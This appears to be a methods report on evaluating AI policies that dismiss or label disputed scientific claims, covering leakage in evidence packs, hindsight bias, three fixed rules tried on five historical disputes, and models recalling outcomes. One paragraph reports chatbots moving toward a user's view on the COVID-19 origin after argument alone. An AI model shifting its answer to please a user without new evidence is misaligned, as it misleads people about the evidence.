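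A document can also give away the answer by leaving something out. One search returned a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and listed no war, so a reader could infer that no war had broken out by 2024. A modern list of diseases caused by a lack of manganese that omitted the barley leaf disease would also suggest that a lack of manganese didn't cause it. A person checking for leaks could easily miss this, because the list wouldn't mention a fungus.

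Finally, the date on a document may be wrong. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Library catalogues can also list a scan of a book's third edition under the year of its first.

### Frozen copies and other safeguards

El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching frozen copies of the web, but didn't test this themselves. FutureSearch makes such copies for its own forecasting tests. While a question is still open, it collects 10,000 to 20,000 pages, and its AI agents later search only that collection. Nobody can do this now for 1998, so the tester depends on what archives and libraries kept. For scientific papers that is often enough, because a volume printed in 1997 can't be updated, so a scan of it is a frozen copy.

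*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks for AI agents, includes a search service that shows the web as it was on a chosen date. In one test, the service returned none of 1,100 items that had appeared after the cut-offs. In 3 of 300 sessions of searching for research papers, however, it returned content that was too new or could not be dated. *OWE-Bench* also tested a model's forecasts on 150 questions from the betting site Polymarket. When the model searched frozen copies of the web, it was about as accurate as the market price on the cut-off date. When search results were only filtered by publication date, its Brier score was 0.052 better than the market's, probably because later information leaked through.

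Frozen collections contain only what somebody saved. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a compromise that takes half of each list of search results from an archive and half from the live web, after screening each page. Pages that fail are not replaced. A tester could use a similar mixture to fill gaps in a pack, but a person should read each live page before it goes in.

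Screening with a language model has a serious drawback for this test. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), the screening model knows the correct answer and blocks pages that seem to reveal it. The paper acknowledges that this can remove legitimate early articles that strongly hint at the outcome. In the barley test, the model would be most likely to wrongly remove the pathologists' own 1993 paper. The case for the fungus would then look weaker than it was at the time, and the policy might dismiss the claim for lack of evidence. *OracleProto* (2026), which compares forecasting tests, gives only partial credit to leak checks that use the known answer or rely on a language model alone.

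A safer use for a language model is to check the policy's answer afterwards. Zhang and colleagues used one to look up when each claim in a forecaster's reasoning became public. When a claim was too recent, the system searched again and based its final forecast only on claims that had passed the check. This cut the influence of leaked claims from 16.7–18.5% to 2.7–4.2%. In the historical test, the tester could look up any fact in the answer that is missing from the pack, since it may come from a leak in the search or from the model's training.

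Even if every document in a collection is dated correctly, the order of search results can reflect what happened after the cut-off. *OWE-Bench* reports that its search service slightly favoured papers that became prominent after the cut-off, about as much as live search does. A tester who took the top ten results would therefore get too many papers that later proved important. Taking every result, or a random sample of them, avoids this.

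### Hindsight in the people who choose the documents

A person who knows how a dispute ended may favour the same papers. Fischhoff's first experiment shows how strongly being told an outcome can affect judgement. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence presenting a different outcome as the real one, so three of the four were told something false.

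Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% probability on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, those told an outcome gave it a higher probability than those who weren't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One fact in the passage was that British officers became cautious only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.3 for those who didn't know the outcome. This matters for evidence packs because choosing documents also involves judging relevance.

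Trying to ignore the outcome didn't help much. In the second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and then answered as they thought they would have without reading it. Their ratings of the reported outcome still rose by 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who didn't know the result. Those who had read an outcome rated it 8.7 points higher than those who hadn't. A tester who asks what a sensible plant scientist would have thought in 1998 faces much the same task.

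Later research suggests that warnings don't solve the problem. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Studies that tried to reduce the bias didn't get smaller effects. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's look back at the field, concludes that warning people has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct earlier perspectives might work. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) found some support for reconstruction in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*. Their participants gave lower probabilities when they were asked to judge with foresight after being asked to judge with hindsight.

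FORRT's replication record *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 work and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and other psychologists repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), the same experiment with 431 Brazilians showed no significant difference, and the effect was only 0.12 when the team pooled all its comparisons. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, the 2021 team also repeated a 1977 experiment on how people judge research results, which is closer to the present problem, and found an effect of 0.40 with 608 people.

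Nobody can say how much hindsight would distort an evidence pack, but it could affect the choice of papers, objections and dates. Somebody who knows that the fungus was the cause will notice the pathologists' most convincing paper and may skip the one with messier results. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained of historians "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". It is also easy to leave out objections that were reasonable at the time. If manganese sprays reduced the symptoms in several field trials, that was good evidence against the fungus in 1998, but it looks like a distraction to someone who knows the answer. Hindsight also makes certain dates attractive, such as the one just before the decisive experiment, which is another reason to fix the time slices by rule.

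These choices would bias the packs in favour of vindicated claims and against mistaken ones. Suppose a policy would dismiss 40% of each group if the packs were fair. With biased packs, it might dismiss 30% of the vindicated claims and 50% of the mistaken ones. The policy would then appear to tell good ideas from bad ones, but the difference would come from how people chose the documents.

Later histories and encyclopedia articles are a risky guide to what belongs in a pack. An article on the barley disease, for example, would probably cite mostly the papers that proved right, even if it showed no hindsight bias. Articles on scientific disputes may show none, since University of Münster's *Reception and production of scientific information in Wikipedia*, a summary of a research project, reports the bias in Wikipedia articles only for disasters.

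### Blinding the people who build the packs

The best protection is to have people who don't know the verdict assemble the packs. A librarian or a student from another field could do this with only the claim, the time slice and the search pattern. Searching a modern database could easily reveal the verdict to them, for example through a title from 2009, so a second person should run the queries, delete everything from after the time slice and pass on the rest. This second person may see the verdict, but has no say in which of the remaining documents go into the pack.

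Blinding works well for obscure disputes like the one about barley, but less well for malaria, because almost everyone knows that mosquitoes carry it. Before starting, each assembler should guess the verdict and say whether they already knew it. If half the claims were vindicated and the assemblers guess correctly 80% of the time, the blinding has mostly failed. The tester can then report results separately for the claims the assemblers didn't recognise.

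Every pack also needs a search for the majority's case. The assembler looks for the latest review or textbook chapter, any published replies to the minority's papers, and the main evidence for the accepted explanation. Each side gets the same number of queries, but not necessarily the same number of documents. If 30 papers supported manganese and three supported the fungus, a pack with three of each would make the field look evenly divided. If the full set is too long to include, the tester can draw a random sample and note the original totals.

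An assembler who hears that the project is about neglected discoveries will assume that every claim on the list proved right. The list should therefore include unmarked *decoy claims*, which may have been mistaken, manufactured or never settled. The control groups of mistaken and manufactured claims already serve as decoys, and the tester can add others that nobody will score.

The tester can also use decoys to measure hindsight directly, with a version of Fischhoff's design. The tester gives the same unsettled claims to two groups of assemblers, telling one group that scientists later accepted them and the other that scientists later rejected them. Both groups follow the normal procedure, and the tester explains the deception afterwards. If supporting papers make up 50% of the documents in the first group's packs and only 35% in the second group's, the procedure isn't keeping hindsight out.

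## Applying three fixed rules to five historical claims

The authority rule dismisses a claim if a named official body denies it. The publication rule dismisses a claim if it lacks peer-reviewed data from two independent groups. The origin rule dismisses a claim only if documents expose a deception. If a rule does not dismiss a claim, it labels the claim "contested".

This trial applies all three rules to five claims:

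1. Bacteria cause most peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. This minority view was right.
2. The virus that causes COVID-19 spreads through the air. This was right too.
3. A bacterium from a Californian lake builds its DNA with arsenic. Honest researchers believed this, and they were wrong.
4. Nobody has proved that smoking causes lung cancer. Tobacco companies manufactured much of the support for this claim.
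5. COVID-19 began with an accident at a laboratory. Scientists have not settled this.

The five claims come from famous disputes, picked because they ended differently, and the dates fall on either side of known turning points. A real test would draw its claims from a sampling frame and choose its dates by rule. The results below therefore illustrate the procedure but can't be used to estimate an error rate.

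The official bodies for the authority rule are the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for ulcers, the World Health Organization (WHO) for both COVID-19 claims, NASA for the arsenic bacterium and the US Surgeon General for smoking.

| Claim | Date | Authority rule | Publication rule | Origin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulcers | 1 January 1985 | Contested | Unsupported (error) | Contested |
| | 1 January 1990 | Contested | Contested | Contested |
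| | 1 March 1994 | Contested | Contested | Contested |
| Airborne COVID-19 | 1 April 2020 | Unsupported (error) | Unsupported (error) | Contested |
| | 1 August 2020 | Contested | Unsupported (error) | Contested |
| | 1 January 2022, after the verdict | Contested | Contested | Contested |
| Arsenic in DNA | 1 January 2011 | Contested | Unsupported (error) | Contested |
| | 1 August 2012, after the verdict | Contested | Unsupported | Contested |
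| | 1 August 2025, after the verdict | Contested | Unsupported | Contested |
| Smoking link unproven | 1 February 1954 | Contested (error) | Unsupported | Contested (error) |
| | 1 February 1964 | Unsupported | Unsupported | Contested (error) |
| | 1 January 1999 | Unsupported | Unsupported | Shown to be manufactured |
| Laboratory origin | 1 April 2021 | Contested, not scored | Unsupported, not scored | Contested, not scored |
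| | 1 August 2025 | Contested, not scored | Unsupported, not scored | Contested, not scored |

A rule makes an error when it dismisses one of the first three claims before the field has reached its verdict, or when it fails to dismiss the smoking claim.

### Bacteria and ulcers

In 1982 two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, isolated a spiral bacterium, later named *Helicobacter pylori*, from the stomach lining. Most doctors at the time blamed ulcers on stomach acid. NIH's *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994) describes how treatment had moved from bed rest and bland food to antacids, and then to drugs that stop the stomach producing acid. These drugs healed ulcers well, but the ulcers kept coming back.

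Warren and Marshall described the bacterium in *The Lancet* in 1983, and in June 1984 they followed up with a study of 100 patients. Almost all the patients with ulcers carried it, and the two doctors suggested that it might be an important cause. (They didn't yet claim that it caused *most* ulcers. A tester would have to use the weaker wording for 1985.)

On 1 January 1985 the publication rule gives "unsupported", because only one group had published data and concluded that the bacterium probably played a part in ulcers. Other laboratories had found it in inflamed stomachs by then, but they had not drawn that conclusion. A more lenient reading of the rule would count those laboratories and remove the error, but the table uses the strict reading for every claim.

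The error ends in November 1987, when a team in Dublin led by J. G. Coghlan reported in *The Lancet* that ulcers returned less often in patients whose infection had cleared. Under the strict reading, an AI following the rule would have dismissed a correct idea for more than three years while doctors already had reasonable evidence for it.

The authority rule never dismisses the ulcer claim. If only the NIH's consensus statements count, the rule had nothing to apply to until February 1994, when the NIH convened a panel on the subject. The panel recommended antimicrobial drugs for every infected ulcer patient, mainly because clearing the infection cut the share of patients whose ulcers returned within a year to below 10%. It was more careful about cause, describing a causal link with ulcers as "more difficult to establish" because researchers had no animal model and most infected people never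 get an ulcer. Two people who swallowed the bacterium, including Marshall, had developed stomach inflammation but not ulcers.

Somebody working quickly might code that phrase as an official denial. Under the rule it isn't one, because calling a claim unproven doesn't count.

The panel's caution also affects the date of the verdict. Popular accounts often date the medical establishment's acceptance to 1994, which is accurate for treatment. For the claim about causes, a clearer source is the Canadian specialists' conference of April 1997. *Canadian Helicobacter pylori Consensus Conference* (Hunt and Thomson, 1998) opens by stating that the infection can cause ulcers and that eradicating it can cure them. A tester who wanted an explicit statement about causes would use 1997 as the verdict date, which adds three years in which a dismissal counts as an error.

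### The WHO and airborne COVID-19

On 7 February 2020, according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, the Chinese scientist Junji Cao told his colleague Lidia Morawska that he feared the authorities would overlook airborne spread. Both study aerosols, particles small enough to float, and they wrote a commentary on the risk together. Meanwhile, the WHO was telling the public, in a video from 28 February, that droplets are too heavy to travel far and soon settle on surfaces. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) reproduces the video's text.

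The WHO first explicitly denied airborne spread a month later. A timeline from *Nature*, *Changing views of how COVID spreads*, quotes the WHO's post of 28 March: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne". The next entry is a scientific brief of 9 July, in which the WHO accepted that it could not rule out short-range aerosol transmission in crowded, badly ventilated rooms.

If the statements in this timeline are the right ones to use, the authority rule fails. It labels a correct claim "unsupported" for 103 days, from 28 March to 9 July 2020, early in the pandemic, when the answer affected whether people wore masks and opened windows.

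However, the result depends on which documents are included. The WHO also published a scientific brief on 29 March 2020, one day after the post. The brief was milder, stating only that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne transmission. If the brief is included, it is the latest document on 1 April, and the label becomes "contested" because the brief isn't a denial. The timeline omits it, which is natural in a history of how slowly the WHO changed its position but is a poor way to build an evidence pack. The omission shows how hindsight can affect the result even when the rule is mechanical. One argument for counting the post when testing an AI system that answers the public is that far more people would have seen it than a technical brief.

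Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, trace the WHO's belief to Charles Chapin, an American public health official who argued in 1910 that infection through the air was very unlikely. He was reacting against the older theory that foul air caused disease. His view became standard, and for about fifty years experts considered airborne spread negligible or minor for every major respiratory disease, until tuberculosis was shown in 1962 to spread this way. Jimenez and colleagues also mention cost as a factor, since better masks for hospital staff and better ventilation are expensive. Morawska and Greenhalgh are among the paper's 23 authors, so this history comes from people who took part in the dispute, although its dates agree with *Nature*'s. If they are right, the denial rested on an old assumption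 as much as on a judgment of new data, and someone applying the authority rule could not tell one from the other.

The publication rule does worse here than the authority rule. In July 2020, 239 scientists in 32 countries supported an open letter asking the WHO to revise its advice, according to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, a study of Canadian news coverage. The publication rule gives the letter no weight because the letter reported no new data. A few weeks earlier, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) had put the claim in the strongest terms in *Identifying airborne transmission as the dominant route for the spread of COVID-19*, but they relied on pandemic trends and the dates of control measures and collected no data of their own. Laboratory work from March 2020 had shown that the virus could survive for hours in artificial aerosols, but the researchers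 concluded only that airborne transmission was plausible.

Two outbreak studies, one of bus passengers in eastern China and the other of a choir in Washington State, satisfied the publication rule in September 2020. Both teams concluded that people had probably been infected through the air. The rule therefore dismissed the claim for more than two months after the WHO had stopped denying it. Even a seemingly modest requirement for data from two groups takes time to meet in a new epidemic, and experts may have good reasons for a belief before anyone has published the studies the rule requires.

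The origin rule makes no error on this claim. According to Jimenez and colleagues, the WHO called the claim that the virus was airborne "misinformation". A looser policy might have labeled the claim manufactured because an official body had called it that, but under the origin rule such an accusation doesn't affect the label.

The WHO changed its wording in stages. It stated in October 2020 that aerosol transmission occurs outside hospitals, and in April 2021 that aerosols can carry the virus further than a metre. The table dates the verdict to 23 December 2021, when the WHO used the word "airborne". In April 2024 it published new terminology that groups short-range and long-range spread together as transmission "through the air". Nogrady (2024) reports that Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's former chief scientist, said in November 2022 that the October 2020 announcement should have come much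 earlier, given the evidence available at the time. Her statement is useful to a tester because it concerns what people could have known then, not only who turned out to be right.

### Bacteria with arsenic in their DNA

Phosphorus is part of the backbone of DNA in every known organism. Arsenic sits directly below it in the periodic table and behaves similarly, which is one reason it is poisonous. In December 2010 Felisa Wolfe-Simon and her colleagues reported in *Science* that GFAJ-1, a bacterium from Mono Lake, could use arsenic in place of phosphorus when phosphorus was scarce. NASA (2010), which funded the work, announced that the finding would alter biology textbooks.

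The authority rule dismisses only what an official body denies, so with NASA as the authority it gives "contested" on all three dates. If the rule also accepted whatever the body asserts, it would have presented a false claim as established fact in 2011. With *Science* as the authority, the rule would give "unsupported" from July 2012. Science News' *Arsenic-based life gets even more toxic* quotes the journal's statement that the bacterium "cannot substitute arsenic for phosphorus to survive".

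On 1 January 2011 the publication rule dismisses the claim because only one group had reported data for it. The table counts this as an error, even though the claim was false, because Wolfe-Simon's team had real measurements and calling the claim baseless would have misdescribed them. The policy should have labeled it a "minority view with evidence" and could still have given it a very low probability.

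Chemists considered the claim very improbable. Benner, Bains and Seager (2013), in *Models and Standards of Proof in Cross-Disciplinary Science*, explain why specialists read the same data differently. All known compounds with the relevant kind of arsenic bond fall apart quickly in water. The team had prepared its DNA in water and the DNA stayed in one piece, so to chemists the team's own results showed that it did not contain arsenic bonds. Geologists are used to minerals in which arsenic and phosphorus replace each other freely, so the claim seemed unremarkable to them. The referees, who reviewed the team's paper as planetary science, recommended it enthusiastically. A tester who relied on planetary scientists to document the view of "most of the field" could conclude that the claim wasn't a minority view.

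Reaves, Sinha and colleagues (2012), in *Absence of detectable arsenate in DNA from arsenate-grown GFAJ-1 cells*, tested the claim on bacteria from the original team. GFAJ-1 grew without arsenic as long as it had a little phosphate, about as much as had contaminated the medium in the first study. The purified DNA contained arsenic at first, but three washes with distilled water removed most of it. Any arsenic still bound to the DNA was below the detection limit, under 0.1% of the phosphorus, whereas the original team had estimated 4%. The DNA was still intact after two months in a refrigerator.

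The replication was imperfect because GFAJ-1 did not grow in the published medium until Reaves and colleagues added a nutrient, and they could not explain why. But a second team, in Zurich, independently reached the same conclusion. *Science* published both papers along with its statement in July 2012, so that is a reasonable date for the verdict.

The verdict "rejected" applies to the 2010 claim, not to every later version of it. In 2012 Wolfe-Simon told Science News that a "very small amount" of arsenic might enter the cells' molecules, which is a much weaker claim. Reaves and colleagues don't rule this out for some small molecules, but they add that such traces would not reduce the organism's need for phosphate.

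In July 2025 *Science* retracted the paper. Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts 'arsenic life' paper* (2025) reports that the editors saw no deliberate fraud, but said the journal now retracts papers whose experiments don't support the key conclusions, which it did not do in 2012. Most of the original authors objected and stood by their data. One of them, Ariel Anbar, says they had already answered the suspicion of contamination in 2011. Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* when the paper was published, asks why they never did the obvious experiments to defend the result if they still believed it. That seems the stronger point about the science, though it doesn't settle whether a journal should retract honest work. Steven Benner doubted the claim from the start but opposes the retraction, according to Scientific American's *'Arsenic Life' Microbe Study Retracted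 after 15 Years of Controversy*. Cowing (2025), in *Science Magazine Retracts NASA Astrobiology Paper*, prints a statement in which NASA declined to support the retraction.

The retraction reduces the number of supporting groups under the publication rule from one to zero. The label doesn't change here, but the same loss would move a claim with exactly two supporting groups from "contested" to "unsupported" because of a new editorial standard, without any new data. The label under the origin rule stays "contested", because that rule accepts a retraction as proof only when the paper was retracted for invented data. An AI system that treated every retraction as a sign of fraud would wrongly accuse Wolfe-Simon's team of deception.

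### The tobacco companies' doubt

On 4 January 1954 American tobacco companies placed a signed advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and announced a committee to fund research.

By then several groups had reported that lung cancer patients were much more likely to be smokers. These included Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, who all reported this in 1950. The publication rule performs well on this dispute. It would have let through the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, because at least two groups had independent data for it, and would have dismissed the claim in the advertisement.

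But the rule was not written for claims like "the link is unproven". No experiment can directly show that proof is missing, so a lenient tester might accept any study that suggested a rival explanation. In 1958, for example, the statistician R. A. Fisher published data on twins which he took to show that genes influence who smokes, and he suggested that the same genes might also cause lung cancer. Fisher was a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers. If a second group had published something similar, the lenient tester would have changed the label to "contested". Under this reading, a company could get past the rule by paying two laboratories to produce such studies.

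In February 1954, the authority rule fails to reject the tobacco industry's claim that the link between smoking and lung cancer is unproven, because the Surgeon General had not yet taken a position. The Surgeon General's report *Smoking and Health*, published on 11 January 1964, concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. From then on, the rule labels the industry's claim "unsupported". The same rule relied on the WHO's position when it wrongly rejected the claim that COVID-19 is airborne. Changing the rule to ignore official bodies would fix that error, but the rule would then no longer reject the tobacco industry's claim.

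The origin rule gives "contested" in both 1954 and 1964. The advertisement openly named its sponsors, and nothing public yet showed that they knew better, as internal documents later did. In 1953 Claude Teague, a scientist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for his employer and found that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Brown & Williamson, another cigarette company, stated the strategy bluntly in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product".

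Researchers led by Stanton Glantz analysed leaked Brown & Williamson papers in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in July 1995. A 1998 settlement obliged the companies to make millions of pages public. A pack from 1 January 1999 therefore contains the proof that the rule requires. The rule also requires the exposed material to make up at least half of the documents supporting the claim. That is likely if the pack consists mostly of industry statements, and less likely if the assembler has also found many sceptics with no industry ties.

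The origin rule misses the tobacco claim until the documents appear, a delay of more than 41 years if one counts to July 1995. By then the rule offered little protection, because the scientific question had been settled for three decades. The rule's requirement for proof also kept it from dismissing any of the three genuine claims. A looser rule, such as one that accepted a credible accusation, would catch some campaigns earlier, but it would also have dismissed scientists' claim that COVID-19 was airborne.

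Calling the science "contested" in early 1954 was not absurd, because some independent statisticians still had honest doubts. But the label omitted that an industry had also begun to manufacture doubt.

### The origin of COVID-19

There are two broad explanations for the virus's origin. One is that it passed to people from an animal, most likely at the Huanan market in Wuhan, where traders sold live wild animals. The other is that it escaped from a laboratory, usually said to be the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which collected and studied bat coronaviruses.

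Supporters of the animal origin point out that many of the earliest known cases clustered around the market, and that the early genetic data suggest two separate jumps into people. Coronaviruses have also made such jumps before. Science-Based Medicine, a blog that defends this explanation, quotes a commentary by 41 scientists that counts at least 12 transfers of animal viruses in 25 years that led to epidemics or pandemics, three of them involving coronaviruses. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market, which is the main gap in the evidence. The authorities cleared and cleaned the market before anyone tested the live animals.

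Supporters of a laboratory origin point out that the outbreak started in a city with a leading centre for research on this family of viruses. They also cite an unfunded 2018 grant proposal in which the institute's American partners described giving bat coronaviruses a feature that resembles one found in the COVID-19 virus. And they argue that China's refusal to share records makes the absence of direct evidence hard to interpret. But nobody has shown that the institute had the virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the outbreak.

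According to the commentary, the evidence favours an animal origin, but a laboratory leak cannot currently be disproved. Official assessments are divided. In March 2021 a joint WHO-China team called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely", but the WHO's director-general said the same day that all hypotheses remained open. Several US intelligence agencies have leaned towards an animal origin with low confidence. The FBI favours a laboratory origin with moderate confidence, as do the Department of Energy (2023) and the CIA (2025) with low confidence. In June 2025 the WHO's advisory group on the question concluded that the available evidence leans towards an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak without information that China had not provided.

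In February 2021, while the origin of COVID-19 was still an open question, Facebook began removing posts claiming that the virus was man-made. It stopped on 26 May 2021, citing the continuing investigations. This was a real anti-manipulation policy, and it resembled the authority rule because Facebook had consulted health organisations when drawing up its list of false claims. The reversal only changed what users could post and is not evidence about the origin of the virus, though some people treat it as a vindication of the laboratory theory. One can criticise the rule for treating an open question as closed and still believe that the virus came from the market.

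A tester would also have to pick one version of the laboratory-origin claim. Facebook's rule named a *man-made* virus, but a natural virus that infected a researcher who was collecting samples would be a laboratory origin too. Science-Based Medicine lists several versions, from a bioweapon to a failed vaccine to a stored bat virus, and presents the contradictions between them as a mark of conspiracy thinking. These are separate claims, and some are far less plausible than others.

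The table shows the three rules' results for the broad claim. The authority rule gives "contested" in 2021, because "extremely unlikely" is not a denial, and again after the advisory group's 2025 report. The publication rule gives "unsupported", because the articles favouring a laboratory origin mostly reanalyse public data. But much of the best-known work on the market also relies on data that Chinese investigators collected, so a strict tester might dismiss both explanations. The origin rule gives "contested" on both dates, because no document shows that the support for the claim as a whole is a deception.

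None of these labels can be scored as right or wrong yet. A tester convinced of the laboratory origin would count the publication rule's label as a dismissal of a vindicated claim. In the earlier invented example, with 7 dismissals among 20 vindicated claims, this would raise the error rate from 35% to 38% (8 of 21). A tester convinced of the animal origin would count the claim as mistaken and leave the rate at 35%. The difference would reflect only the tester's opinion, yet a handful of such cases could change which of two policies looked safer.

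Pressing a chatbot for a verdict doesn't help. Silent Lunch's *A Brief Example of the Problem With Wikipedia and LLMs* presents a laboratory origin as at least as likely as a natural one. It reports that Gemini and ChatGPT first leaned towards an animal origin, which it attributes to Wikipedia, and that both moved towards the writer's view after he argued with them. The exchange shows at least that an answer can change without any new evidence about the virus, and someone with the opposite view might have moved the chatbots the other way.

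The claim stays in the "unsettled" category until investigators find something that ends the dispute, such as an infected animal or a laboratory record.

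## Testing a language model that already knows the outcome

A language model that applies the authority, publication or origin rule may have been trained on texts that reveal how a dispute ended. For example, a current model given the ulcer pack of 1 January 1985 can draw on later texts that name *Helicobacter pylori* as the main cause of ulcers. This memory leakage usually makes a policy look safer than it is.

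### How memory changes the error rates

A model that remembers that a claim was vindicated will tend not to dismiss it, which lowers the false-positive rate on vindicated claims. It will also tend to flag a campaign it remembers investigators exposing, which lowers the missed-manipulation rate. Both error rates are therefore lower than they would be if the model didn't know the outcomes.

Suppose a model would dismiss 25% of vindicated claims if it relied on the packs alone. It recalls the outcome of 40% of the claims and never dismisses those, so only the other 60% can produce errors:

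measured rate = (1 − 0.40) × 25% = 15%

With 20 vindicated claims, the tester would count three dismissals (15%) instead of five (25%). If the tester knew that the model recalled 40% of the outcomes, dividing 15% by 0.6 would give the true rate, but only if the model would otherwise have dismissed the recalled claims as often as the rest. Models probably recall famous disputes most often, and if official bodies had denounced those claims, the true rate could be well above 25%.

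For genuine hypotheses that proved wrong, memory instead raises the measured dismissal rate. If the same model would dismiss 25% of them on the packs alone, but remembers that 40% of them failed and dismisses all of those, the measured rate is 0.6 × 25% + 40% = 55%. The policy would then appear to dismiss 15% of the hypotheses that proved right and 55% of those that proved wrong, when without memory it would dismiss 25% of both.

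Comparisons between policies are safer if both run on the same model. If that model recalls 40% of the outcomes, true dismissal rates of 25% and 45% would appear as 15% and 27%, which shrinks the difference but keeps the order. With two models, the order can change. A policy with a true rate of 30% would appear to have a rate of 12% on a model that recalls 60% of the outcomes, while a better policy, with a true rate of 20%, would appear to have a rate of 16% on a model that recalls only 20% of them.

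### Telling a model to forget

The cheapest remedy is an instruction such as "use only what was known on 1 January 1998". Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tried two such prompts on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, with three kinds of question:

- 675 questions about facts that changed, such as who was president of the United States in 2022.
- 303 words with new meanings. With a cutoff around 2010, for example, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock.
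- 689 questions about the effects of later events. With a cutoff in 2018, a model should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 hadn't happened yet.

The prompt moved the answer towards the earlier state of knowledge for about 82.5% of the facts and 70.0% of the words, but only 19.2% of the questions about effects.

A question about ulcers in 1985 is partly easy and partly hard. The model can state the old view that acid causes ulcers, much as it can name an earlier president. Deciding how seriously to take Warren and Marshall's study of 100 patients is probably harder, like the Olympics question, because later knowledge can influence that judgement without appearing in the answer.

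Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of silent influence in forecasts in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Of these, 201 were resolved before any of the models' training data ended, so the models had probably read the answers. The other 276 were resolved after all nine models' data ended. Li and colleagues then told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If this had worked, the models should have been about equally accurate on both sets. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If so, knowledge of famous scientific disputes will also be harder to suppress than knowledge of obscure ones.

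The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the problem. Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning and checked it for information from after the cutoff. They found none in 98.8% of the answers from reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems at length, and 98.2% of the answers from the others. Yet the reasoning models had the larger remaining gap, 0.097 versus 0.067. So a tester can't rule out that memory influenced a label just because the model's explanation contains nothing from after the time slice.

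Gao and colleagues had found that reasoning models were *better* at forgetting. On the questions about effects, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in about 71% of cases and OpenAI's o3 in about 51%, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17% for GPT-4o. The results may conflict because the two experiments measured different things. Gao and colleagues checked whether a model switched from one of two answers to the other, while Li and colleagues' measure also detects when memory shifts a probability slightly. A model could switch its answer while memory still influenced its confidence.

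Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved the cutoff instruction by making the model write two short sentences before it answers. One states the cutoff, and the other recalls relevant facts from before it, with their years. In the barley test, the sentences might be "My knowledge ends on 1 January 1998" and "In 1993 two pathologists reported a soil fungus in diseased barley". Asai and colleagues used questions about effects from the earlier experiment and counted only answers that were correct for the cutoff date:

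| Model | Cutoff instruction alone | With the two sentences | With "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 58.6% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 66.4% | 25.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 70.2% | 61.2% |

The two sentences helped every model, but the best result in the table still has a failure rate of about 30%. Asai and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning did worse because it leads a model to mention what happened next.

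They also asked Llama about 900 historical events, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event. The two sentences raised the average success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. However, they asked only whether each event had ever occurred, and the correct answer under a cutoff was always "no", so a prompt that just made the model more inclined to say no would also have scored well.

That matters because a model can exaggerate its ignorance. A model that plays a doctor from 1985 might dismiss the ulcer claim more firmly than a careful reader of the pack would have, which would make the false-positive rate look too high. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar exaggeration. Current models asked to write like people of the past tended to caricature the period, for example by adding "thees and thous" to dialogue where they didn't belong.

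### Training a model to leave later facts out

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, retrained models to stop citing evidence from after a given date. For each training question, the model writes several answers, each containing a list of dated evidence, some reasoning and a prediction. A checking program counts the items dated after the cutoff. If any answer in the group contains such an item, every answer receives a reward based only on its own number of late items, *n*:

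reward = exp(−0.5 × *n*)

An answer with no late items scores 1, an answer with one scores 0.61, and an answer with two scores 0.37. The model receives a reward for accuracy only when none of the answers in the group has a late item.

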